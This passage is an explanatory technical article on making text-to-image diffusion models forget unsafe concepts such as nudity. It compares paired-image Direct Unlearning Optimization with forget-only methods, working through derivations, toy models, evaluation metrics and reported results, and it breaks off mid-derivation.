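# Unlearning in image generators with and without paired safe images

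## How image generators are made to forget, and what examples that takes

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses some ability, or the influence of some of its training data, without training it again from the start. For image generators, which turn a written prompt into a picture, the usual aim is to stop the model from producing a kind of unsafe image, such as nudity or graphic violence. The models learn to produce such images because developers train them on huge collections of pictures from the web, some of which are unsafe. A provider can instead leave the model unchanged and screen its outputs with a classifier, but *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2024) points out that classifiers block some harmless pictures by mistake and that anyone who downloads an openly released model can easily get round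 them.

Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO) trains image generators on pairs of images, each with an unsafe image and a safe counterpart that matches it in everything except the unsafe content. Providers often have the unsafe images but not the counterparts. How much the counterpart contributes, and what could replace it, depends on how these models learn.

### Adding noise and taking it away

The generators in this literature are diffusion models. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the standard recipe. Training takes a clean image $x_0$, picks a step $t$ between 1 and $T$ (1,000 in their experiments) and mixes in random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

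$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows. With their settings the image's weight in the mixture is below one per cent by the last step, so $x_T$ is noise for all practical purposes. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise. Training lowers the squared difference between the two:

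$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\big\|^2$$

This is the noise-prediction error. Generation runs the process backwards. It starts from pure noise and at each step removes part of the predicted noise and adds back a little fresh noise, until a picture is left. A model given the same random numbers and prompt produces the same picture, so its pictures can be compared before and after unlearning.

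Unlearning methods also use the noise-prediction error to measure how likely the model is to produce a particular image. The exact likelihood is impractical to compute, because it would require summing over every path from noise to that image. Ho and his co-authors instead minimise an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood. They show that, up to constants, this bound is a weighted sum of squared noise-prediction errors, one for each step. A low error therefore goes with a high likelihood. Intuitively, a network can separate noise from an image only if it has already learned roughly what the image looks like.

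The error is still only a stand-in for the likelihood, because it comes from a bound and the loss above drops the bound's weights, which makes the nearly clean steps count for less. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Ho and colleagues found that dropping the weights made the pictures much better and barely changed the bound on the likelihood (3.75 bits per dimension, against 3.70 with the weights). The error is a worse stand-in in models compressed to generate images in two to eight steps. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Patel, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in an ordinary diffusion model, the noise error at a given step is a fixed multiple of the error in the reconstructed image. Some compressed models blend the noisy input into their output, which breaks this proportion. In the paper's tests, DUO and related methods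 unlearned less well on such models.

A text-to-image model also takes in the prompt. An encoder turns the words into vectors $c$, and the network mixes these into its prediction through layers known as cross-attention. To make pictures follow the prompt more closely, developers use a technique from *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022): they train one network both with the prompt and with an empty one, $\varnothing$, and at generation time they exaggerate the difference between the two predictions by a factor $s$:

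$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

Negative guidance uses the same formula to steer away from something. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) describes the standard rule, in which unwanted words such as "nudity" replace the empty prompt and each step moves the picture away from them. This doesn't change the model's weights, so whoever runs the model can leave the negative prompt out.

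### Forgetting a concept and forgetting particular pictures

*Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* (Park and Park, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of unlearning. Concept unlearning stops a model from producing a category of image, such as nude pictures. Data unlearning removes the influence of individual training samples, such as a photograph of someone's face that they have asked a company to delete.

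The difference matters because only data unlearning has a clear standard of success. *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues, 2025) states that the model should behave like one trained from scratch without the pictures in question. This test doesn't work for concepts because a model may produce problematic images that were never in its training set, as *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) notes. Filtering the training data and starting over is not reliable either. According to *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026), it often discards vast amounts of data, lowers image quality and frequently leaves some of the targeted material in place. Researchers therefore judge concept unlearning by whether the unsafe content is gone from the model's output and whether everything else still works.

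The forget set contains the unsafe images whose content the model should stop producing. Data unlearning targets only these images, while concept unlearning uses them as samples of everything the model should forget. Concept unlearning fails if the model can no longer reproduce those exact images but still generates new ones like them.

### From matched pairs to unsafe images alone

Suppose a provider's users have reported 200 generated images for nudity, and the reporting tool saved the images but not the prompts. The provider has only those images and the model. Its options depend a good deal on what else it can add.

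**Matched pairs** supply the most information about what to forget and what to keep. For each reported image, the provider would need a second one showing the same person clothed, in the same pose, light and room. The model should forget what differs within a pair and keep what the two images share. Park and colleagues give the example of a naked woman in a forest, where a clothed version in the same forest shows that the model should keep both the woman and the trees. Someone would have to make all 200 counterparts, because the reported images came from a generator and show scenes that never took place, so no archive holds clothed versions of them.

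**Unmatched safe images** correspond to the unsafe ones only as a group. The provider might collect several hundred pictures of clothed people indoors, none of them tied to a particular report. These pictures still indicate roughly what should appear in place of nudity. *Unlearning Concepts in Diffusion Model via Concept Domain Correction* (2024) works at this group level, training a classifier against the generator so that the outputs for the unwanted concept come to resemble, as a population, the outputs for a harmless "anchor" concept. Unmatched images don't show which feature in which picture was the problem.

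**A retain set** holds examples of what the model should still be able to produce. They can be unrelated to the unsafe images, such as pictures of street scenes, food and dogs, so the provider could download a public collection of photographs in an afternoon. A retain set protects the content it covers but doesn't specify what should replace the unsafe content. Sometimes it is still the best option available. Patel and colleagues otherwise train on pairs, but they found no natural safe counterpart when they removed whole objects such as golf balls or churches. They dropped the safe half of the comparison and kept a separate term that protects the other object classes.

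**An unlabelled mixture** is a set of unsorted images, most of them harmless and some not, such as everything the service generated last month. If the provider used it as a retain set, it would train the model to keep some of the content it wants to remove. But the mixture and the 200 known cases together suit positive-unlabelled learning, in which a classifier learns from confirmed examples of one class and an unlabelled set that contains both classes. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) trains such a classifier during image generation and uses it to steer away from an undesired condition. The original training set is also a mixture, and Alberti and colleagues subtract the forget set's share of the loss from the loss on the whole set. This subtraction is exact if the forget set contains every unsafe image in the training set.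 The provider can't be sure that it does, because users will have reported only some of the unsafe images they saw.

**Unsafe images alone** are where the provider actually stands. Park and Park write the general objective for the two commonest cases side by side. With $L_F$ for the noise-prediction error on the forget set and $L_R$ for the error on the retain set, training minimises

$$-L_F + L_R \quad \text{with a retain set,} \qquad\qquad -L_F \quad \text{without one.}$$

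The second expression is gradient ascent, training that raises the model's error on the unsafe images. It contains no term for anything worth keeping.

### What a provider has besides examples

"Nothing else" referred only to example data. Methods also use other things, most importantly the model itself. A frozen copy from before unlearning, called the reference model, preserves the generator's original behavior, and training can keep the new model close to it. The provider can also use the model to generate a few thousand pictures of ordinary subjects, which make an adequate retain set, though this takes some computing time.

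As Komaei Koma and colleagues describe, many methods start with no images and have the model generate its own forget set from a list of forbidden prompts. A provider with only 200 unsafe images can generate thousands by prompting the model with the concept's name, such as "nudity". But Park and colleagues argue that a method tied to one word misses "naked", "erotic" and the many indirect ways of asking for the same picture. Some unwanted content, such as a private person's face, may also have no name that the model knows.

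A classifier that detects unsafe content can sort an unlabelled mixture into a forget set and something close to a retain set. An image editor can turn a forget set into matched pairs. In DUO, the diffusion model itself does the editing. It adds noise to an unsafe image, then removes the noise under guidance away from "naked" and towards "dressed". DUO's pairs therefore require no photographs, but they do require a name for the concept and a model that can make the edit.

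This complicates comparisons between paired and forget-only methods. A forget-only method has no example data except the forget set, but one that also relies on the word "nudity" may use more information than its label suggests. For the 200 reported images, the provider often needs to work out which of these other inputs it can get, because each can produce some of the examples it lacks.

### How researchers measure the result

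Park and colleagues measure forgetting by defence success rate, the share of generated images in which a detector finds no unsafe content, usually for prompts designed to get round the unlearning. For nudity, they use NudeNet, a program that labels exposed body parts, and count an image as unsafe if any of four labels appears. For violence, they ask GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, a yes-or-no question.

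Patel and colleagues use the same name for a different quantity, the percentage fall in the number of detections compared with the original model. Suppose the original model produces an unsafe image for 50 per cent of test prompts and the unlearned model for 5 per cent, with one detection per unsafe image. The unlearned model would score 95 per cent under the first definition and 90 per cent under the second. The original model would score 50 per cent and zero, so figures from the two papers should not be compared directly.

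Both versions also depend on the starting noise. Komaei Koma and colleagues changed only the noise for prompts that had looked safe with the benchmark's fixed noise, and the forbidden content came back in up to 55 per cent of the new images, depending on the unlearning method. A score based on one image per prompt can therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

The other measures concern what the model should have kept. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPIPS, a distance between two images designed to agree with human judgement. Pixel-by-pixel comparison agrees poorly with human judgement because, for example, blurring a photograph changes its look a lot but its pixel values only a little. LPIPS passes both images through a neural network trained on some other visual task and compares the activations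 inside it, with weights fitted to people's answers about which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. Zero means no difference. Prior preservation is 1 minus the LPIPS distance between the images that the original and unlearned models produce from the same prompt and starting noise. It is a strict test, because a different but equally good picture lowers the score.

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares whole collections. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it. An image-recognition network turns every real and every generated picture into a vector of features, and the measure fits a Gaussian distribution to each collection, with means $\mu_r, \mu_g$ and covariances $\Sigma_r, \Sigma_g$:

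$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID is better. Park and colleagues compute it on 30,000 examples from MS COCO, a set of captioned everyday photographs, where Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 13.52 before any unlearning. Because FID doesn't compare individual pairs of pictures, a model could change every image and keep its score, as long as the collection as a whole still resembled real photographs.

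CLIP score measures how well a picture fits its prompt. CLIP is a network that maps images and texts into one shared space, and *CLIPScore* (2021) proposed using it to judge captions without a human-written reference. The score is the cosine of the angle between the image and text vectors, with negative values set to zero. The original version multiplies this by 2.5, as *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) sets out. Unlearning papers seem to omit that factor and report the cosine on different scales. Park and colleagues report 30.95 for the original Stable Diffusion, apparently the cosine times 100, while Patel and colleagues report 0.3061 for one of their starting models, which looks like the cosine itself.

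## Why an unsafe image alone does not say what to forget

Most of what a reported image shows is harmless. A generated picture of a naked person in a hotel room also contains a face, a bed, lamplight and the general look of a photograph. Gradient ascent raises the model's error on all of it. Park and colleagues call this problem ambiguity, and their case for DUO's pairs runs roughly as follows:

1. An unsafe image contains harmless content as well as unsafe content.
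2. An objective that only moves the model away from the image penalises everything in it.
3. A safe counterpart contains the same harmless content. If training penalises the unsafe image and rewards the counterpart, whatever the two share cancels out.
4. Only the unsafe content is left over, so the model forgets only that.

In the example of the naked woman in a forest, Park and colleagues suggest that a model trained without the clothed version would also get worse at generating women and forests. They present this as an intuition and illustrate it with a diagram. Their ablations vary the number of pairs and the strength of the regularisation, but none removes the safe images. A simple calculation shows when the argument holds.

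### A model with three weights

Suppose a toy model gives every image a score, which is high if the model is likely to produce that image. Three numbers $x$ describe each image, showing whether it contains nudity, a woman and a forest, respectively. The score is a weighted sum of these numbers, $\text{score}(x) = w \cdot x$.

Park and colleagues' unsafe image is $x^- = (1,1,1)$. One training step of size $\eta$ that lowers its score gives

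$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(1,1,1).$$

All three weights fall equally, and the model becomes less likely to produce women and forests by exactly as much as it becomes less likely to produce nudity. The safe counterpart is $x^+ = (0,1,1)$. A step that lowers the score of the unsafe image and raises that of the counterpart gives

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\big[(1,1,1) - (0,1,1)\big] = w - \eta\,(1,0,0),$$

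and only the weight for nudity falls.

A real forget set has many images, and the training step follows their average. Suppose every image shows a nude woman and a third of them show a forest. The average is $(1, 1, \tfrac13)$, so the forest loses only a third as much as before. If the other images show kitchens, beaches and other settings, each setting loses only a little. Variety in the forget set therefore protects content that varies, but it doesn't protect the woman, who appears with nudity in every image. Nothing in the forget set distinguishes the two, and 200,000 such images would be no better than 200. A provider whose users report nudity has this problem, because practically every reported image will show a human body.

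The forget set lacks examples of women without nudity. In this toy model, those examples don't have to match particular unsafe images. If every picture in a separate collection shows a clothed woman and a third show a forest, the collection averages $(0,1,\tfrac13)$, and subtracting that average leaves $(1,0,0)$ again. The difficulty is getting the proportions right. If 40 per cent of the safe pictures showed forests, the subtraction would leave $-\tfrac1{15}$ for the forest, and training would make forests slightly more likely. A matched pair cancels whatever the two images share, including things nobody thought to count, such as camera angle or film grain. A retain set of street scenes and dogs would do little to protect the model's ability to draw women, because it contains hardly any.

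### Describing a concept through many contexts

If variety spares content that varies, then describing a concept in many settings ought to do less damage than describing it in one. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, come close to testing this, with prompts instead of images. Many unlearning methods work from a single phrase. They train the model to respond to "Barack Obama" as the reference model responds to "a man", which serves as the replacement target. Pham and colleagues' method, Diversified Unlearning, adds contexts to the phrase, typically 20 of them, which a language model writes. For a context $c$, an unwanted concept $c_e$ and a harmless stand-in $c_a$, it minimises

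$$\big\|\epsilon_\theta(c + c_e) - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(c + c_a)\big\|^2,$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's prediction. Obama waving becomes a man waving. The context stands on both sides, so this is really a pair made of words, the counterpart of $(1,1,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$ in the toy model. The experiments therefore test variety and matching together and can't separate them.

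Adding contexts to existing methods mostly improved the results. Pham and colleagues tested this with five methods, removing ten celebrities at once from Stable Diffusion. A vision-language model rated how much the generated people resembled the real ones, from 0 to 100. With ESD, an early and widely used method that trains the model away from a concept's name, the removed celebrities' rating fell from 11.8 to 5.5. The rating of 15 other celebrities, whom the model should still be able to draw, rose from 31.7 to 46.2. With AP, a method designed to protect the concepts most sensitive to erasure, the other celebrities' rating rose from 15.0 to 51.2. But with UCE, which rewrites the attention layers by formula, their rating fell from 31.4 to 24.4.

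The results for objects are just as mixed. When the researchers removed five kinds of object at once using contexts, a classifier's top five guesses included the right answer for 91 per cent of the ESD model's pictures of other objects, up from 63 per cent without contexts. For two other methods, the figure fell: from 94 to 76 per cent for AGE and from 75 to 57 per cent for ACE. Both methods removed the five objects more thoroughly with contexts, so stronger erasure may explain some of the loss.

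Contexts beyond the first few made little difference. For the actor Henry Cavill, five contexts cut ESD's resemblance rating from 8.2 to 0.35 and raised the other celebrities' rating from 82.4 to 86.9. With fifty contexts, the ratings were 0.05 and 87.8. This is roughly what one would expect if much of the improvement comes from matching, since matched contexts cancel whether there are five or fifty.

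Work by Pham and colleagues hints at what happens when the contexts don't cancel. They found that feeding whole contextual prompts into methods like UCE often made the model forget far too much, including shared features such as waving and smiling, though they give no figures. They attribute this to the text encoder, which blends the name and the context into one representation, so suppressing it suppresses both. Their remedy keeps 99.9 per cent of the name's own embedding, mixes in 0.1 per cent from related words, and adds those words to the list of things to preserve.

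The study is least informative about nudity, the case that matters most here. The training prompts include "nudity man", "nudity woman", "nudity portrait" and "nudity torso". Nearly every prompt names a person or a body, so variety alone can't protect the model's ability to draw people. With ESD, adding contexts cut the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet found across 4,703 test images from 377 to 212, but with ACE the number rose from 39 to 49. To check what the models had kept, Pham and colleagues used only FID and CLIP score on everyday COCO captions. A model could get noticeably worse at drawing people and still score well on these averages.

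### Losing the person along with the nudity

In *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this loss. They removed nudity, Van Gogh's style or the tench, a freshwater fish, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each, they chose one co-occurring concept that should survive: people for nudity, stars for Van Gogh's style and fresh water for the tench. After removing nudity, they prompted the model for portraits such as "a person depicted in plain profile portrait". They then used CLIP to compare each picture with the word "person" and with 80 unrelated object names. The score is the share of pictures that matched "person" best.

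The table gives this score for some of the methods they tested. It also gives the percentage of images with nudity, both for ordinary risky prompts and under an attack that learns a new input embedding from unsafe images to bring the concept back.

| Method | Nudity, ordinary prompts (%) | Nudity, under attack (%) | "Person" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.2 | 56.8 | 0.97 |
| SPM | 14.1 | 38.4 | 0.96 |
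| MACE | 0.0 | 61.8 | 0.95 |
| ESD | 3.2 | 53.4 | 0.89 |
| AGE | 0.2 | 27.3 | 0.79 |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.6 | 65.5 | 0.36 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 19.6 | 0.11 |
| ReCARE | 0.0 | 11.1 | 0.94 |

The problem is worst in STEREO, which searches for embeddings that bring nudity back and then erases those too. This makes it hard to attack, but only 11 per cent of its portraits register as people. MACE blocks nudity completely for ordinary prompts and keeps people, but the attack restores nudity in 62 per cent of images. Among the older methods in the table, those that best resisted the attack also tended to preserve people less well, though AdvUnlearn did badly at both.

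The exact scores deserve some caution. They correlated well with human counts (0.905), except for STEREO, whose images often contained figures so degraded that people could barely recognise them. The ranking of the methods also changed when Kim and colleagues replaced CLIP with SigLIP, a similar network, although they concluded that it stayed the same. AdvUnlearn, second from the bottom with CLIP, came top with SigLIP at 0.80, above the original model's 0.47. STEREO's loss is better established, because Kim and colleagues also found it with a separate person detector. They changed the harmless words that STEREO uses as reference points and asked the resulting models for "A person". The detector found a person in 44 per cent of images when the words were the class names of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, in 92 per cent when the word was "figure", and, oddly, in only 64 per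 cent when it was "person" itself.

ReCARE, Kim and colleagues' own method, uses no paired safe images. Its 500 target images all come from one prompt, "A photo of a nude person", so a person appears in nearly every one, just as the woman does in the toy forget set. ReCARE uses CLIP to find the words that best fit these images, then discards groups of words that are too close to "nudity" or too far from it. The remaining words, 40 to 70 for a typical target, serve as a text retain set, and training keeps the model's predictions for them close to the reference model's. They also help define what the model should predict in place of nudity. The person score stays at 0.94.

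An unsafe image alone does not separate the person from the nudity, so the method gets that information from CLIP's vocabulary and a rule about distances between words. Without the rule's filtering, the person score fell to 0.88 and the attack succeeded for 27 per cent of images instead of 11. The rule is imperfect, since the final list for nudity includes "mistress" and "physique" alongside "person" and "human".

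The study doesn't show whether these losses also occur with paired methods, because none of the methods it compares trains on unsafe images together with matched safe ones. The toy model predicts that pairs would prevent this kind of loss, since the person appears in both images, but that prediction relies on an assumption that real networks don't satisfy.

### When two concepts overlap inside the model

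The toy model gives nudity, women and forests separate weights. A neural network spreads what it has learned about all three across the same parameters, so changing what it has learned about one may change another. We can represent this in the toy model by giving each kind of content a direction instead of a weight. Let $u$, $v$ and $f$ be unit vectors for nudity, women and forests. Suppose nudity and women overlap, with $u \cdot v = 0.5$, while forests overlap with neither.

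Training on the unsafe image alone now moves the weights by $-\eta(u+v+f)$, which lowers the scores for nudity and for women by $1.5\eta$ each. Training on the pair moves the weights by $-\eta u$, which lowers the nudity score by $\eta$ and the women score by $0.5\eta$. For the same amount of forgetting, the pair now does half as much damage as the unsafe image alone, whereas before it did none. The safe image's own score also falls by $0.5\eta$, because the objective rewards only the gap between the two images. The pair still identifies the unsafe content perfectly, but the model can't change that content without changing something else.

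Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that some of this damage is unavoidable for any method. They look at the activations in one cross-attention layer halfway through generation, which give one vector per prompt. The prompts that produce horses occupy a region $R$ of this space, and the prompts that produce donkeys occupy another. After widening each region by a small radius, Wang and colleagues define the entanglement of a target $u$ as the share of its region that other concepts also occupy:

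$$\kappa = \frac{\text{vol}\big(R_u \cap \bigcup_{c \neq u} R_c\big)}{\text{vol}(R_u)}.$$

Their theorem concerns a model that, whatever the prompt, shows the target with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. Let $\gamma$ bound the average distance that unlearning moves the activations for prompts about other concepts, and let $L$ be the most that the probability of showing a concept can change per unit of movement. Then

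$$\gamma \;\geq\; \kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}.$$

After unlearning, a prompt that used to produce a horse every time must do so with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This probability changes by at most $L$ per unit of activation movement, so the prompt's activation must move by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Prompts for other concepts that fall in the shared region must move about as far. If at least a share $\kappa$ of the prompts for other concepts fall in that region, prompts for other concepts move by at least $\kappa$ times that distance on average. With Wang and colleagues' estimates for horses ($\kappa = 0.81$, $L = 0.174$) and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this average is about 4.4 units. For castles, where $\kappa = 0.27$, it is about 1.5 units.

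$\kappa$ measures how much of the horse region other concepts cover. The proof needs at least the same share of prompts for other concepts to fall in this shared region, which Wang and colleagues state as an assumption. This seems implausible for a model trained on thousands of concepts. Ponies and donkeys may cover most of the horse region, but most prompts that aren't about horses are about things far from it, such as teapots and streets. The bound is more believable if it only covers a target's close neighbours.

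Wang and colleagues tested how 13 unlearning methods affect close neighbours of the target in Stable Diffusion 1.4, with dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles as targets. They used a CLIP classifier with 65 possible labels to check whether the target was gone and whether its neighbours were still recognisable. On average over the five targets, no method removed the target from more than 90 per cent of images while keeping neighbours above 80 per cent of their original recognition rate. TRUST, which retrains only the neurons most closely tied to the target, came closest, removing the target from 94 per cent of images and keeping neighbours at 76 per cent of their original rate. STEREO removed the target almost completely, but neighbours kept only 18 per cent of their original rate, compared with 71 per cent for unrelated things such as cacti.

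The measured damage also grew with entanglement. STEREO's preservation was 32 per cent for the neighbours of castles, the least entangled target, and under 2 per cent for those of dogs, the most entangled. But the neighbours of "dog" were all dogs: puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever. A model that has forgotten dogs ought to fail on these, so the result counts correct forgetting as damage. The neighbours of horses have the same problem, since they include mares and stallions. The neighbours of castles are mostly different kinds of building, such as palaces and cathedrals, so the least entangled target also had the fairest test. In a later comparison with five more targets and four methods, preservation fell much less steeply, from an average of 65 to 59 per cent as the entanglement estimate rose from 0.37 to 0.83.

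None of the 13 methods trains on matched image pairs, so these measurements don't show how a paired method would do. But the theorem doesn't depend on how a method trains the model, so if its assumptions hold, it covers DUO too. Applying it to unsafe images would still require estimating how much nude and clothed people overlap inside the model, and Wang and colleagues didn't test harmful content.

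Even then, the theorem gives a minimum distance that the activations must move but does not determine how bad the resulting pictures look. The activations for a prompt asking for a clothed woman could move a long way, and the model could still produce a clothed woman. A safe counterpart may help preserve such outputs because it gives training an example of what the model should still produce.

Park and colleagues warn that DUO may damage harmless concepts that closely resemble the unsafe one. To check, they removed violence, which includes blood, and compared pictures of ketchup, tomato sauce and strawberry jam before and after. They also compared pictures of men and women before and after removing nudity, and concluded that DUO largely preserved these harmless concepts. The test can't show how much of this preservation is due to the pairs, because DUO also has a term that keeps the model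 close to its original behaviour.

For the cases that remain, they suggest adding similar harmless concepts to the paired data, though they haven't tried it. The toy model gives a reason to think it could work. If training must also keep the score for women fixed, it can move the weights along $-(u - 0.5v)$, the part of the nudity direction that doesn't overlap with women. Nudity then falls by $0.75\eta$ per step instead of $\eta$, and the score for women doesn't change. Finding that direction takes further examples of the neighbour as well as the image pair, and those examples could come from an ordinary retain set, as long as it contains the right people.

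## Direct Unlearning Optimization: learning from unsafe and safe images in pairs

DUO applies the toy model's subtraction to a real image generator. To do this, Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) needed closely matched pairs and a loss that compares the two images in each pair. They made the pairs with an existing image-editing technique and took the loss from research on training language models to follow human preferences.

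### Making a safe counterpart

Writing two prompts, such as "a naked woman in a forest" and "a dressed woman in a forest", and generating a picture from each does not produce a suitable pair, because changing the prompt changes much more than the clothes. Even if both pictures start from the same noise, the two prompts lead to slightly different predictions at the first step, and every later step builds on the one before. The differences can grow until the pictures show different women in different places.

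In the toy model, such a mismatch would occur if the safe picture came out with a beach instead of a forest. With a fourth number for beaches, the unsafe image is $(1,1,1,0)$ and the safe one is $(0,1,0,1)$. Subtracting the safe image from the unsafe one leaves $(1,0,1,-1)$, so training would remove forests along with nudity and make beaches more likely.

DUO instead edits the unsafe image itself, using a technique that Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*, introduced for turning rough coloured strokes into realistic pictures. SDEdit adds enough noise to hide an image's details while leaving its layout, then lets a diffusion model denoise the result. DUO makes each pair as follows:

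1. Generate an unsafe image. An existing one will also do, as NAVER Cloud's *Putting a stop to dangerous imagination* (2025), a plain-language account of DUO from one of the organisations behind it, explains.
2. Add noise up to 0.75 of the schedule, which is step 750 out of 1,000.
3. Denoise from there, with an unsafe word such as "naked" as the negative prompt and a safe word such as "dressed" as the positive one.
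4. Run a detector on the edited image and discard the pair if it still finds unsafe content.

The amount of noise determines how much of the original image survives. Meng and colleagues found that more noise makes the result more realistic but less faithful to the input, and that values between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well for their strokes and collages. DUO's input already looks realistic, but DUO adds more noise than this to hide enough of the body for the model to paint clothes over it. With Stable Diffusion's standard noise schedule, the original image has a weight of about 0.24 in the mixture at step 750, and the noise has a weight of 0.97. The broad arrangement of light and colour can survive that, but a face probably won't. Patel and colleagues make pairs in the same way but stop at 0.6, where the original image has a weight of about 0.40.

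The safe counterpart is therefore not an exact match, and the detector checks only that the edited image is safe, not that the woman, her pose and the trees are still there. Random differences matter little because they average out over many pairs, but systematic differences remain. If the dressed versions tended to have plainer backgrounds, training would push the model to forget busy backgrounds too. The editing might also leave a visible trace. Since only the safe images were edited, the loss would then penalize the absence of that trace just as it penalizes nudity.

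The provider with 200 reported images can use this procedure even though the reporting tool didn't save the prompts that produced them. The procedure needs the images and two words, but not the prompts.

### From a preference to a loss

DUO treats each pair as a preference for the safe image over the unsafe one. Its loss comes from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) developed for language models. At the time, developers usually trained a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on it. DPO replaces both steps with a single loss. The derivation is the same for images as for text.

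It starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every image $x$ a reward $r(x)$ and turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that someone prefers one image to the other:

$$P(x^+ \text{ preferred to } x^-) = \sigma\big(r(x^+) - r(x^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A difference of 2 gives 0.88.

Now suppose we knew the rewards and wanted a generator $p$ that earns high ones without straying far from the reference model. Preference learning usually expresses this as maximising

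$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,r(x) \;-\; \beta\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if they are the same and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the reference model.

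This problem has an exact solution:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The reason is that the objective equals $-\beta\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*) + \beta\log Z$, and this is largest when the divergence is zero, at $p = p^*$. The solution takes the reference model's probabilities and rescales them by reward. If two images were equally likely before and one has a reward lower by $2.3\beta$, it becomes ten times less likely than the other.

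Nobody can compute $Z$, because it is a sum over every possible image. DPO gets round this by solving the equation for the reward instead:

$$r(x) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} + \beta\log Z$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so $\beta\log Z$ cancels. What remains involves only the generator and its frozen copy, and we can train the generator directly to make the recorded preferences likely:

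$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^+)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^-)}\right)$$

A diffusion model needs one more step, because its likelihoods are impractical to compute too. Diffusion-DPO, an earlier adaptation meant for making pictures that people like better, replaces them with noise-prediction errors. Patel and colleagues set out when this replacement is exact. Take a noisy image $x_t$ and suppose that the model's beliefs about the clean image behind it form a Gaussian distribution, centred on the model's own reconstruction and with the same fixed variance $\sigma_t^2$ in both models. The log of a Gaussian density is a constant minus the squared distance from the centre, divided by $2\sigma_t^2$. In the ratio of the two models the constants cancel, and the error in the reconstruction is a fixed multiple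 of the error in the noise. This gives

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_0\,|\,x_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0\,|\,x_t)} = -\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{2\bar\alpha_t\sigma_t^2}\,\Delta_\theta(x), \qquad \Delta_\theta(x) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)\|^2.$$

The quantity $\Delta_\theta(x)$ is the change in an image's noise-prediction error since unlearning began. It is positive if the model has become worse at this image and negative if the model has become better. Patel and colleagues call the Gaussian assumption coarse, since many different clean images could have produced the same noisy image. In practice, Diffusion-DPO also replaces the factor in front with a constant and absorbs it into $\beta$. This changes how much each noise level counts, but not whether a change in error counts as an improvement or a deterioration.

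Putting this into the DPO loss and adding a second term, which keeps the model's output on pure noise unchanged, gives DUO's complete loss:

$$L_{\text{DUO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\big[\Delta_\theta(x^+) - \Delta_\theta(x^-)\big]\Big) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_T,T) - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_T,T)\big\|^2$$

The signs here differ from those in Park and colleagues' paper. Two of their printed equations have a plus sign before the unsafe image's reference error, where the derivation requires a minus. With the plus sign, the number inside $\sigma$ would already be large before training began, and training would hardly change the model. Their printed complete loss also puts the second term under the leading minus sign, which would reward the model for drifting. Both look like typesetting errors. The first term as given here follows from the derivation, and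 Patel and colleagues restate it in the same form.

### What training does to each image

The loss depends on how much worse the model has become at the unsafe image than at the safe one. Its gradient shows how it acts on each. Writing $E^+$ and $E^-$ for the model's current errors on the safe and unsafe images, the gradient of the first term is

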